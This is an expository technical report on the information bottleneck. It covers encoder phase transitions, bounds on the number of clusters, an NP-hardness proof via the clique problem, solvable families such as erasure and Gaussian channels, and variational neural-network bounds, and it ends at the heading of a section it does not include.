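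When the best encoder for the biased coin changed, the new symbol started at probability zero, so the information in T rose continuously. Here the whole noisy copy replaces the blank at once, so the information jumps.

With three symbols, annealing makes the switch too late in both directions. As beta rises, it stays with the empty summary until 2.041, then jumps to 0.26 bits. As beta falls, it keeps the noisy copy until 2.010, when the copy has shrunk to about 0.065 bits, then drops to zero.

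Agmon proved that a jump in the optimal encoder of a finite problem always comes with a straight segment on the curve. The encoders on either side of the jump are both optimal at the same beta, so every mixture of them is optimal too, provided T records which encoder was used. The segment would have zero length if both encoders gave the same point on the curve, but Agmon knows of no such case.

If the number of clusters is fixed, there may be no symbol left for that record. Parker, Gedeon and Dimitrov (2022), in *The Lack of Convexity of the Relevance-Compression Function*, studied this case numerically, using data from a mixture of four Gaussians and a related objective that rewards H(T|X) instead of penalising I(X;T). The trivial solution became unstable at beta = 1.0387, and a branch of other encoders ran from there back to beta = 1.0375 before turning. The encoders on this backward stretch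 solved the constrained problem, but minimising the Lagrangian never selected them. Parker and colleagues conclude that the trade-off curve is neither convex nor concave when such a branch exists. For the bottleneck, this holds only while the number of clusters is fixed, because extra symbols allow recorded mixtures, which fill the dents in the curve.

### Why stronger compression can need more symbols

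On the straight segment, the mixture uses n + 1 symbols, one for the blank and n for the noisy copy. Benger and colleagues prove that no optimal encoder on this segment can use fewer.

J touches the envelope below Rc only at the origin. For a budget strictly between 0 and Rc, every symbol of an optimal T must therefore either be blank or carry exactly Rc bits about X, and both kinds must occur. Each non-blank symbol raises the probability of one input above 1/n and lowers that of every other input below 1/n. If T had only n symbols, at least one would be blank, so the other n − 1 at most could not raise the probability of all n inputs. Some input would then have an average probability below 1/n, which contradicts the uniform distribution of X.

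For three inputs, T needs three symbols when the budget is at least 0.116 bits, four when it is smaller but above zero, and one when it is zero. A smaller budget can require more symbols because the objective penalizes information about X, and the extra symbol, a blank, contains none. At 0.058 bits, the four-symbol T has an entropy of 1.79 bits, more than the 1.58 bits of a three-symbol noisy copy, although it contains less information about X.

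The result contradicts Agmon's argument that the number of clusters in an optimal encoder cannot fall as the limit on I(X;T) is relaxed. However, the number does not fall here as beta rises, if we ignore the mixtures at exactly beta = 2.013. Agmon's algorithm follows beta, so the example does not undermine running it from high beta to low.

The n + 1 symbols are also needed only for exact optimality. With a budget close to zero, two symbols come very near the curve. One occurs almost all the time and carries almost no information, and the other is rare and makes a single input more likely.

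### How the bound on T's alphabet was settled

Witsenhausen and Wyner showed in 1975 that n + 1 symbols always suffice. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (Tang and Han, 2026) gives a short argument for a related problem, in which T is chosen to make the error of a later yes-or-no test fall as fast as possible. The same argument works for the bottleneck.

For each symbol t, we list n + 1 numbers: a 1, the first n − 1 entries of its posterior, and the divergence of that posterior from p(x). If T has at least n + 2 symbols, these lists are linearly dependent, so we can shift probability among the symbols without changing the total probability, the distribution of X or I(X;T). I(T;Y) changes in proportion to the size of the shift, so it does not fall in at least one of the two directions. We shift in that direction until some symbol's probability reaches zero, drop that symbol,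 and repeat until n + 1 symbols are left.

At a fixed beta, the same argument shows that n symbols are enough. The Lagrangian combines both information terms in one score, so the shift no longer has to preserve I(X;T). This removes the divergence from the list, leaving n numbers.

For two decades researchers confused the bound for the curve with the bound for the Lagrangian. *On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck* (Tang and Chen, 2026) traces the claim that n symbols suffice for the curve to a 2003 paper by Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby. If the curve has no straight segments, each point is the only minimiser of the Lagrangian at some beta, so the bound for the Lagrangian covers the whole curve. On a straight segment, many points minimise the Lagrangian at the same beta, and the bound guarantees only that at least one of them has an n-symbol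 encoder.

In 2020, Asoodeh and Calmon published a proof of the claim that T never needs more than n symbols when X has n values. They showed that n symbols suffice at the extreme points of the attainable region and filled in the rest by time-sharing, which means using one encoder for part of a long block and another for the remainder. A block code can do this because sender and receiver agree on the schedule in advance. A single summary T has no schedule, so it has to record which encoder produced it, which can take an extra symbol. Their theorem is therefore false for the curve when n is three or more.

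*A Class of Nonbinary Symmetric Information Bottleneck Problems* (Dikshtein and Shamai, 2021) was the first attempt to solve the Hamming channel. It relied on the erroneous 2020 bound and so gave J as the bottleneck curve at every budget. Dikshtein and Shamai checked the formula numerically for three symbols and found agreement, but J and the true curve differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit in that test, so a plot could not have revealed the mistake. Asoodeh co-authored the 2023 paper that corrected both results.

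The Hamming example needs at least three input values, so it left open whether a binary X could ever require three symbols. Tang and Chen proved in October 2026 that two symbols are enough for any distribution of X and any number of labels for Y. This was previously known only for symmetric noise, from Mrs. Gerber's Lemma.

Their proof starts from the fact that all the posteriors of an optimal T are lowest points of a single function. Since X is binary, each posterior is one number r, the probability that X is 1. Apart from special cases, the function is φ(r) plus a straight line. If it had three separate lowest points, it would need two humps between them, and so two separate stretches where it curves downward. It curves downward where the curvature of the entropy of Y, divided by the curvature of h(r), exceeds 1/beta. That ratio equals

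1 − Σ p(y|0) p(y|1) / p(y|r),

where the sum runs over the labels and p(y|r) is the probability of y when X is 1 with probability r. Each p(y|r) is a straight-line function of r, so its reciprocal is convex and the ratio is concave. A concave function exceeds a given level on at most one interval. There is therefore room for one hump and two lowest points.

In the remaining case, the function is completely flat. This happens when Y is a copy of X with random blanks, because I(T;Y) is then a fixed fraction of I(X;T). Every encoder with the right I(X;T) is equally good, and a two-symbol noisy copy can achieve any value of I(X;T).

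The argument for binary inputs relies on the posteriors lying on a line, so that one of any three is between the other two. With three input values, the posteriors lie in a triangle, where there is no such order, and the landscape of the Hamming channel has four equally deep dips at the critical beta. The general bound is therefore 2 symbols for binary inputs and n + 1 for every larger n. Tang and Chen leave open which inputs with three or more values need only n symbols.

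### Choosing the number of clusters in software

A program that minimises the Lagrangian at a fixed beta never needs more clusters than X has values. A program that must meet a particular limit on I(X;T) should allow one more. Merging inputs with the same p(y|x) does not change the curve, so both counts can use k, the number of distinct distributions p(y|x), in place of the number of values of X. Tang and Han use this reduction to lower their bound to k + 1 when there are two labels, and in the bottleneck it works for any number of labels.

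A user can also add the extra symbol after the optimisation. If a small change in beta makes I(X;T) jump past the target, the solutions on either side of the jump are the ends of a straight segment. Choosing between these two solutions at random, and recording in T which one was used, can give any point on the segment. This works only if the solver has found the global optimum on both sides.

Finding the jump may require spare clusters. Agmon's test for a singular matrix can detect a jump only if the program uses at least as many clusters as the larger of the two encoders. The Hamming channel shows that this minimum may not be enough. With three symbols, the noisy copy at beta = 2.013 is an isolated solution, and the switch cannot be detected from the equations. Adding a fourth symbol, even one with probability zero, makes the mixtures with a blank detectable.

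The foothold test detects the same switch by computing whether a blank added to the noisy copy would grow. The blank's growth factor is below 1 when beta is above 2.013, exactly 1 at the switch, and above 1 when beta is lower. Computing this factor is faster than waiting for the blank to take over. At beta = 2.010, the blank grows by only about 0.01% per round, so it needs some 9,000 rounds to grow by a factor of e.

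For photographs or documents, n can be so large that n + 1 clusters would be useless advice. Hirche and Winter (2020), in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function*, give an approximate bound that depends on the number of labels m and not on n. They group inputs whose label distributions are within a distance ε of a common one. At most (2/ε)ᵐ groups are necessary, and restricting T to that many symbols lowers the curve by at most

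2ε log m + (1 + 2ε) · h(2ε/(1 + 2ε)).

This is a weak worst-case guarantee. With ten labels and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 0.21 bits and up to 10²³ symbols. Real data often contain far fewer distinct label distributions, and Hirche and Winter suggest counting those. If every picture has exactly two of ten labels, there are at most 45 pairs, so grouping pictures by their pair loses nothing.

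## Edges of a graph: why no efficient general solution is expected

The Hamming channel has a complete solution because its symmetry reduces the search over posteriors to a curve in one variable. Most tables have no such symmetry. In October 2026 Bruno and Vaccaro proved that finding the bottleneck optimum for arbitrary tables is NP-hard, whether the problem sets a limit on I(X;T) or a trade-off parameter beta. A program that solved every table efficiently could also be used to check whether a social network contains a large group of people who are all friends with each other, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

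### Cliques, P and NP

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between pairs of them, called edges. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge. The clique problem is to decide whether a given graph has a clique of k vertices.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since 300 people make only 44,850 pairs, but finding such a group is hard. Even a graph of 100 vertices has about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 vertices, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying all the groups.

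Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The class NP contains those where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the clique problem, a list of 300 names is such evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the clique problem is NP-hard.

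One can prove that another problem is NP-hard by translating the clique problem into it. The translation, called a reduction, must run in polynomial time and preserve the answer. Bruno and Vaccaro turn a graph and a number k into a table p(x,y), and the optimum for that table shows whether the graph has a clique of k vertices.

Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Most computer scientists believe they differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence that they differ from 95 to 96 per cent after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related statement about algebraic formulas.

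### A random edge and one of its endpoints

Let X be a directed edge of a graph, chosen uniformly at random, with each edge counted once in each direction. Let Y be one of its two endpoints, chosen with equal probability. The direction doesn't affect Y and only simplifies the algebra. A summary T of X might record which part of the graph the edge lies in.

Set beta to 2. For any distribution Q over the directed edges, define its cost as

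H(Y) − ½ H(X),

where both entropies are computed as if X had distribution Q. This is half the function φ from the noisy coin. The bottleneck Lagrangian then becomes

I(X;T) − 2 · I(T;Y) = 2 · (average cost of the posteriors) − 2 · (cost of p(x)).

The last term is fixed, so the best encoder minimizes the average of the remaining terms over its posteriors. A posterior keeps their sum low by leaving much uncertainty about the edge and little about the endpoint. This requires many edges among few vertices, and a clique has the most edges possible for its number of vertices.

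For a clique of j vertices, the uniform distribution covers j(j − 1) directed edges, and Y is uniform over j vertices. Its cost is

log j − ½ log[j(j − 1)] = −½ log(1 − 1/j).

| Posterior uniform on | H(X) | H(Y) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single edge | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| A triangle | 2.585 | 1.585 | 0.292 |
| A clique of four | 3.585 | 2 | 0.208 |
| A clique of five | 4.322 | 2.322 | 0.161 |

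Larger cliques therefore give lower objective values. The reduction also requires that no distribution, uniform or not, gives a lower value than the uniform distribution on the largest clique.

### The floor under the cost

Let π be the distribution of Y when X has distribution Q. Draw two vertices independently from π, and write π × π for the distribution of the resulting pair. Expanding the divergence gives

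D(Q‖π × π) = 2H(Y) − H(X),

which is twice the cost. So the cost of Q measures how far a random edge is from two independent draws of its endpoints.

Two independent draws often fail to form an edge, because they may pick the same vertex twice or two vertices with no edge between them. Let s be the probability that they do form an edge. Q puts all its probability on edges, so its divergence from the distribution of two independent draws is at least log(1/s), and the cost is at least ½ log(1/s).

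Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that s is at most 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the number of vertices in the graph's largest clique. In a pentagon, for instance, the largest clique is a single edge, so the limit is 1/2. Drawing from all five vertices equally gives only 2/5, while drawing from two neighbouring vertices reaches 1/2. Substituting the limit into the bound gives

cost of Q ≥ −½ log(1 − 1/ω),

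exactly the cost of the largest clique. A graph with triangles but no clique of four has no posterior cheaper than 0.292, and a clique of four allows one at 0.208. Bruno and Vaccaro write that ChatGPT drew their attention to the relevance of the Motzkin–Straus theorem.

### Padding the graph

The floor alone does not determine the optimum, because the posteriors must average to the uniform distribution over all edges, and the largest cliques may leave some edges out or overlap on others. Bruno and Vaccaro avoid this by enlarging the graph.

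For every edge of the original graph, the construction adds k − 3 new vertices and joins them to each other and to both ends of the edge, forming a padding clique of k − 1 vertices. Every edge of the enlarged graph belongs to exactly one padding clique. All the neighbours of a new vertex lie in its own padding clique, so the enlarged graph has a clique of k vertices only if the original graph had one.

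One encoder, T₀, records which padding clique contains X. Each of its posteriors is uniform on a clique of k − 1 vertices. If the original graph has no clique of k vertices, all these posteriors lie on the floor, and T₀ is optimal. Its score depends only on k and the number of edges at each vertex, so it is easy to compute without knowing whether a larger clique exists.

If the original graph has a clique of k vertices, a second encoder, T₁, does better. When X is an edge of that clique, T₁ outputs a star with a small probability p. Otherwise it does the same as T₀. The posterior after a star is uniform on the edges of that larger clique, so it has a lower loss than any posterior of T₀.

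Take k = 4 and let the original graph be a clique of four vertices, which has six edges. The padding adds one vertex per edge and turns each edge into a triangle. The enlarged graph has 10 vertices and 36 directed edges, and the scores at beta = 2 are:

| Probability p of a star | Average cost | I(X;T) − 2 · I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, which is T₀ | 0.2925 | −0.4717 |
| 1/36 | 0.2917 | −0.4732 |
| 1/4 | 0.2884 | −0.4799 |
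| 1 | 0.4025 | −0.2516 |

The probability must be small because the star takes edges from the padding triangles. At p = 1 each triangle loses a side, leaving a two-edge path with a penalty of 0.5. For small p the gain is proportional to p, while the loss from the triangles is proportional to p². Bruno and Vaccaro set p to 1/[4(k − 1)²], which is 1/36 here, and prove that T₁ then beats T₀ by a definite margin in every graph with a clique of k vertices.

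A hexagon also has six edges but no clique of four. After the same padding, T₀ scores −1.2516, and no encoder scores lower. One can therefore decide the clique problem by comparing T₀'s score with the true optimum, since the graph has a clique of k vertices exactly when the optimum is lower.

The reduction runs in polynomial time, although the tables become large. A graph with n vertices gives at most n⁴ inputs and n + n³ labels, so a graph of 100 vertices could need a table of up to 100 million rows. This makes the reduction impractical for finding cliques, but the table's size is still bounded by a fixed power of n.

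### A good encoder that is hard to certify

In these tables, a good encoder, T₀, is easy to write down, but it is hard to find out whether a better one exists. T₀ satisfies the self-consistent equations, so the alternating algorithm never leaves T₀ if it starts there.

The foothold test, which checks whether a new symbol with a tiny probability would grow, makes this precise. For T₀ at beta = 2, the growth factor of a symbol with prediction r works out as

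[(k − 1)/(k − 2)] · (probability that two independent draws from r form an edge).

By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the largest value of this factor over all distributions r on the vertices is exactly 1 when the graph has no clique of k vertices, and above 1 otherwise. For the clique of four, a symbol that gives equal probability to its four vertices has a factor of 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125, so it would grow by 12.5 per cent in a round. Finding the r with the largest factor amounts to finding the size of the largest clique.

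### Fixed budgets and other values of beta

The same tables show that the constrained problem is NP-hard. Without a clique of k vertices, every encoder satisfies

I(T;Y) ≤ ½ I(X;T) + c,

where c is the constant for which T₀ gives equality. With such a clique, T₁ lies above this line. The reduction must choose a budget R without knowing whether the clique exists, and at first this looks circular because T₁ is defined only if it does. But I(X;T₁) depends only on k and the number of edges in the original graph, so R can be computed in advance. In the example, with p = 1/36, the budget is 2.576 bits. The line allows 1.5238 bits about Y at that budget, and T₁ carries 1.5245.

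Nothing is special about beta = 2. Bruno and Vaccaro extend the result to every fixed rational beta above 1 by replacing Y with a target Z that either reveals less than Y or sometimes reveals more:

- If beta is above 2, Z equals Y with probability 2/beta and is blank otherwise. The blanks reduce the relevant information by the factor 2/beta, so beta · I(T;Z) equals 2 · I(T;Y), and every encoder keeps its old score.
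- If beta is between 1 and 2, Z reveals Y with probability 2 − 2/beta and reveals X itself otherwise. Every encoder's score is then its old score multiplied by beta − 1.

At beta = 5, Z shows Y 40 per cent of the time. At beta = 1.25, it shows Y 40 per cent of the time and X the remaining 60 per cent. The proof also covers irrational values of beta that a computer can approximate quickly. At beta = 1 or below, the problem is easy because the trivial solution is optimal.

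The privacy funnel, where T must reveal much about X and little about Y, is also NP-hard. Bruno and Vaccaro keep X and both encoders but choose a different Y, which either identifies the edge exactly or narrows it to two edges that cannot belong to the same clique. Knowing which clique contains X then determines which of the two edges it is.

### How accurate an approximation can be

A user rarely needs the exact optimum, so it matters how large an error the proof allows. The score of T₁ beats that of T₀ by very little, and an approximation with a larger error could not tell the two cases apart. With n inputs, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within

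1/(27 · n^1.5) bits

of the minimum of I(X;T) − 2 · I(T;Y). Bruno and Vaccaro's own figure has 54 in place of 27, because they use the reciprocal convention and their objective is half as large.

They then strengthen the result by adding many isolated edges to the graph before padding it. The isolated edges create no cliques of interest, but they increase the number of inputs while k stays the same. For any fixed α above 0, this rules out an error of

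1/(18 · n^(1+α)) bits

at beta = 2. At other rational values of beta, this limit is multiplied by beta − 1 or by 1, whichever is smaller. For the height of the bottleneck curve at a given budget, the corresponding error is 1/(96 · n^(1+α)) bits.

These errors are tiny. For n = 1,000, the first bound is about 0.000001 bits and the second, with α = 0.01, is about 0.00005 bits. These figures only indicate scale, since the theorem is about how the difficulty grows, not about any particular table of that size. Errors this small matter in a proof, as the mistaken formula for the Hamming channel showed, but they hardly matter to someone grouping words or documents.

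The proof cannot establish hardness for an error of order 1/n, because the margin between the two encoders shrinks like 1/(n · k²). Limiting k would not help, since for any fixed k, checking every set of k vertices solves the clique problem in polynomial time. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether approximation within 1/n, or within some constant number of bits, is also NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that is always accurate to a hundredth of a bit could therefore exist even if P differs from NP.

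### What the theorem leaves possible

Unless P equals NP, no formula that can be evaluated in polynomial time gives the optimum for every table. Asoodeh and Calmon do describe the optimum exactly for every table, using the lower convex envelope of a function of the input distribution at each beta, as with the noisy coin. But with a thousand inputs, that function is defined over a 999-dimensional space, and the theorem implies that no efficient method can find its envelope in every case.

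The theorem also does not rule out methods whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Until recently, many computer scientists would have doubted that such methods exist for NP-hard problems of this kind, because of a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted that conjecture.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. There is no reason to expect a table of words and newsgroups to encode a clique problem, and restarts or annealing may well find its optimum. But the theorem does not guarantee this, and neither does a good result on another table.

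In the hard tables, the number of labels grows with the graph because every vertex is a label. If the number of labels is fixed, the problem can be approximated efficiently through its rate-distortion form. The method places a fine grid over the possible predictions of Y, gives T one symbol for each grid point, and keeps those predictions fixed. This makes the problem convex, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds its global optimum, and refining the grid brings that optimum as close as desired to the true one. A thousand points make a fine grid for two labels, but for 50 labels even a coarse grid on which every probability is a multiple of 0.1 has about 63 billion points.

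The problem stays hard even if the table has no zeros. In the reduction, each input has only two possible labels, whereas the convergence proof for Huang and El Gamal's solver assumes that every label is possible for every input. Occasionally replacing Y with a random vertex would satisfy that assumption. If this happened rarely enough, it would change the scores by less than the margin between T₀ and T₁, so the table would still reveal the clique.

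Bruno and Vaccaro think that perhaps the most important open problem is to find an efficient approximation with a proven guarantee. They also suggest looking for properties of p(x,y) that make an exact solution possible.

### The erasure channel and other solvable families

The erasure channel is the simplest solvable pair. Y equals X with probability 1 − δ and is otherwise a blank, and the blanks occur independently of X. A blank reveals nothing about T, and an unerased Y reveals everything X does. For every encoder, therefore,

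I(T;Y) = (1 − δ) · I(X;T).

Every encoder lies on the same straight line, whatever the distribution of X, so the bottleneck curve is (1 − δ)R up to R = H(X). Each input bit in the earlier example of a noisy line with blanks is a case of this. The best T carries no information about X when beta is below 1/(1 − δ) and determines X when beta is above it. At that value, all encoders score the same. Varying beta therefore finds only the two ends of the line, as when the input determines the label.

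Asoodeh and Calmon describe this as the worst case for the bottleneck, because the curve is the straight line from the origin to (H(X), I(X;Y)), and no bottleneck curve falls below that line. The privacy funnel has the same solution as the bottleneck in this case, because all encoders with the same I(X;T) reveal the same amount about Y. The opposite extreme is when the input determines the label, which makes the curve as high as the data processing inequality allows.

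Bruno and Vaccaro count only a handful of families with a known exact curve. The table below gives the curve in bits, for budgets R up to H(X):

| X and Y | Bottleneck curve | An optimal T |
|---|---|---|
| Fair bit and a copy flipped with probability a | 1 − h(a ∗ h⁻¹(1 − R)) | X with random flips |
| Fair bit seen through any noise that treats 0 and 1 alike | The curve above, averaged over the noise levels a | X with random flips |
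| Any X, and Y = X with random blanks | (1 − δ)R | Any encoder with I(X;T) = R |
| Y = f(X) | min{R, H(Y)} | The label, sometimes blank, up to R = H(Y) |
| Uniform X on n ≥ 3 symbols, all errors equally likely | Upper concave envelope of J(R) | A noisy copy of X, sometimes blank at small R |
| Two Gaussian variables with correlation r | −½ log[1 − r²(1 − 2^(−2R))] | X plus Gaussian noise |
| Jointly Gaussian vectors | Sum of such curves, with R divided among the directions | Noisy projections of X |
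| Jointly stationary Gaussian processes | Water filling over frequencies | Filtered X plus Gaussian noise |

The second row follows from the first. Noise that treats 0 and 1 alike is equivalent to flipping the bit with a random probability a, where Y also reveals a. The same noisy copy of X is optimal for every a, so it is optimal for the mixture. Erasing a fair bit is an example, with a = 0 when the bit arrives and a = 1/2 when it does not.

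Independent pairs from the table can also form larger solvable problems. Solving each pair separately at the same beta gives the best T, as it did for the two Gaussian coordinates and the two input bits sent over the noisy line.

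## Images known only through samples: bounds that a neural network can optimise

All the solvable families start from a known p(x,y), and nobody knows this distribution for photographs. Even for grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. The alternating algorithm needs a row p(t|x) for each of them, and no computer could store that table. It also needs p(y|x), but a dataset contains only tens of thousands of images, usually with one label each.

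A usable encoder has to be a function of the pixels, such as a neural network, and a program has to be able to estimate its training objective from a small batch of images. If a program instead treated the 60,000 different MNIST training images as the whole table, each image would determine its label and T = Y would be optimal at every finite beta above 1, but the encoder would have no row for a new image.

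### Two bounds in place of two informations

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) found an objective that a neural network can optimise using only sample images, in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. The two information terms are hard to compute because they involve p(t) and p(y|t), which depend on what the encoder does with every possible image. Alemi and colleagues replaced p(t) with a fixed distribution r(t), and p(y|t) with a decoder q(y|t), a second network that predicts the label from T.

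I(X;T) is the average over images of D(p(t|x)‖p(t)). With r(t) in place of p(t), the average becomes

average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) = I(X;T) + D(p(t)‖r(t)).

The extra divergence cannot be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(X;T). The bound is exact when r(t) equals the true p(t).

For the other term, take the average of log q(y|t) over images, labels and symbols:

average of log q(y|t) = −H(Y|T) − average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t)).

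Since I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T), this gives the lower bound

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|t).

The bound is exact when the decoder gives the true probabilities. To estimate the average, a program draws an image and its label from the dataset and then draws t from p(t|x). The last step uses the Markov condition T-X-Y, because t depends on the image alone. The decoder predicts Y from T alone, so the model also contains the chain X-T-Y, as *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out. The data need not satisfy this chain.

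Together, the bounds give a loss for each training example:

D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) + beta · log[1/q(y|t)].

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the average loss. After subtracting the constant beta · H(Y), this average is never below the bottleneck Lagrangian. Without that subtraction, it equals the free energy of the alternating algorithm plus the constant beta · H(Y|X). The alternating algorithm could set the two auxiliary distributions to their exact values in every round, but here the chosen r(t) and the decoder network limit how close they can get.

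Alemi and colleagues put their multiplier on the compression term, so their values of 0.001 and 0.01 correspond to betas of 1,000 and 100 in this report. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) writes the same loss with beta on the prediction term, as this report does.

### Sampling through a Gaussian encoder

For each image, the encoder network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of T. If r(t) is a standard Gaussian, the first term of the loss has an exact formula,

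½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats,

with the sum over coordinates. The second term needs a sample of T. Drawing it directly would leave no obvious way to compute how a change in the network's weights changes the result. The program therefore draws ε from a standard Gaussian and sets

t = μ + σ · ε.

All the randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on the weights, and t is a smooth function of μ and σ. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train both networks together. A single draw of ε per image gives a gradient that is noisy but correct on average.

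### The 2016 experiments

Alemi and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST. Their encoder had two layers of 1,024 units and gave T 256 coordinates. The decoder was a simple linear classifier. They trained for 200 passes through the data and compared the result with ordinary networks that used other methods against overfitting:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.38% |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | 1.34% |
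| Penalty on overconfident predictions | 1.36% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% |
| Variational bottleneck, beta = 1,000 | 1.13% |

On 10,000 test images, Alemi and colleagues' method made 25 fewer mistakes than the ordinary network. The inventors of the confidence penalty reported a 1.17 per cent error rate for it with slightly different settings, which would reduce the new method's lead over the penalty to four images. Alemi and colleagues said that they would need much more experimentation to show that their method was the best.

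The best results came at values of beta between 100 and 1,000, where the upper bound on I(X;T) was between 10 and 100 bits, compared with about 3.3 bits in the label. At much larger beta, the noise shrank towards zero and the network overfitted. Below a beta of about 100, the error rose sharply. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to T having too few bits to distinguish ten digits, but the exact objective keeps the full label at every beta above 1 when labels are certain, so the collapse comes from the bounds or the training. A version with only two coordinates still classified well at beta = 10.

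"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" tests the method on ImageNet, using features from an existing network that was 80.4 per cent accurate. At beta = 100, the network with the bottleneck reached 80.12 per cent with about 45 bits per image, compared with 78.75 per cent for a similar network without it. The paper also tests an attack that alters 30 images so that the networks will classify them as soccer balls. The attack succeeded on all 30 images with the ordinary networks and on 17 with the bottleneck, although the bottleneck network still misclassified many of the other 13.

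The method is still used. *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026), for example, applies it inside a robot's control network to filter out redundant information.

### How a loose bound changes the answer

A small example shows the effect of r(t). Let X be a fair bit and Y = X. At beta = 2, the bottleneck Lagrangian is lowest when T is an exact copy of the bit and so carries 1 bit of information. Now let T be a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and mean m or −m, depending on the bit. Let r(t) be a standard Gaussian, and suppose the decoder is perfect.

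The loss is then lowest at about m = 0.87 and σ = 0.50. Its first term is almost exactly 1 bit, but T carries only 0.84 bits, and guessing the input from the sign of T fails about 4 per cent of the time. Two narrow, well-separated clusters would be a better summary, but a single bell curve fits them badly, and the first term of the loss includes that mismatch. Training therefore settles on a noisy copy of the input, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

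A more flexible r(t) would help. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a variant that would also help, the conditional entropy bottleneck, which uses a separate distribution q(t|y) for each label. The average of D(p(t|x)‖q(t|y)) is an upper bound on the waste, I(X;T|Y). In the example, each label's q(t|y) can match its cluster exactly, so the bound equals the true waste, which is zero, and nothing keeps the clusters from separating.

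Another problem is that the optimum of the variational loss depends on the decoder as well as on p(x,y). Mutual information is the same for every invertible transformation of T, so a representation that encodes the label in a complicated way can have as much information about Y as one that encodes it simply, but a linear decoder can recover the label only from the simple one. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, treat dependence on the decoder as desirable, because a representation is useful for classification only if the classifier at hand can use it. That is a good reason to prefer the bound in practice, but the result no longer estimates the bottleneck curve.

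### An estimator with one unknown function

Lingyi Chen and colleagues wanted to estimate the curve itself. Their method, in *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach*, starts from the same loss and substitutes the best possible encoder for given r(t) and q(y|t). This is the exponential rule from the self-consistent equations, and it leaves

−average over x of ln { average over t of exp[beta · Σ p(y|x) ln q(y|t)] },

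where t has distribution r(t) and the inner sum runs over labels. The encoder has disappeared from the formula. Chen and colleagues then remove r(t) as well. Any distribution of a continuous T can be produced by applying some function to standard Gaussian noise z, so they feed z straight into a network that outputs label probabilities. That network, q(y|z), is the only unknown left, and no fixed r(t) can make the answer too high.

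The lowest value of the sampled loss provably converges to the true minimum as the number of samples grows, provided the network is large enough, though training may not find that lowest value. The number of samples needed may also be impractically large. When T carries R bits about an input, only about one draw of z in 2^R matters for that input, so a 10-bit summary needs thousands of draws and a 45-bit summary needs far too many to compute.

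Chen and colleagues tested the estimator on a table with nine inputs and two labels, and on a Gaussian pair with Y equal to X plus noise. As the number of samples rose from 32 to 64 to 128, the estimated curves moved steadily closer to the exact ones. On MNIST, the estimator's points lay almost on the theoretical curve, while the variational bottleneck's points lay well below it. The points clustered at the corner, as they should for a fixed beta when each image determines its label.

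The MNIST comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the formula above uses an image only through p(y|x), which for a labelled digit is simply its label. The list of labels alone would give the same result. To summarise a new image, a user would first need a classifier to supply its p(y|x). Chen and colleagues have the better estimate of the curve, but the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues had to learn its encoder from the pixels and can therefore process an image nobody has labelled.

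### Information estimated from a finite sample

Even an exact optimiser would face sampling error. Suppose someone labels 60,000 different pictures by tossing a coin. The true information between picture and label is zero, but each picture in the sample has only one label, so the picture determines the label and the estimate is one bit. If the pictures are instead summarised with ten symbols, chosen before anyone sees the labels, the estimate is too high by only about 0.0001 bits on average, because thousands of pictures share each symbol.

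Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, turned this observation into guarantees. For an encoder fixed in advance and m independent pairs, the error in I(T;Y) is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(3k + 2) · ln m · √ln(4/δ) / √(2m) + [(n + 1)(k + 1) − 4]/m nats,

where k is the number of symbols of T and n the number of labels. The number of possible inputs does not appear, so the guarantee holds even for images. It is a worst-case figure, though, and often a weak one. For ten symbols, ten labels, 60,000 pairs and 95 per cent confidence, it allows an error of 3.1 bits, nearly all the information there is. With a hundred times as many pairs, it allows 0.44 bits.

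Training fits the encoder to the same sample, which breaks the assumption that the encoder is fixed in advance. Shamir and colleagues have a second bound for this case, which gets tighter as p(t|x) varies less from one input to another and reaches zero when T is independent of X. This supports the idea that compression limits overfitting. But a simplified version of the bound, for the worst-case encoder, grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which makes it useless for images. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) continues this line of work with error bounds for deep networks that depend on the degree of compression instead of the number of parameters.

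### Training on wrong labels

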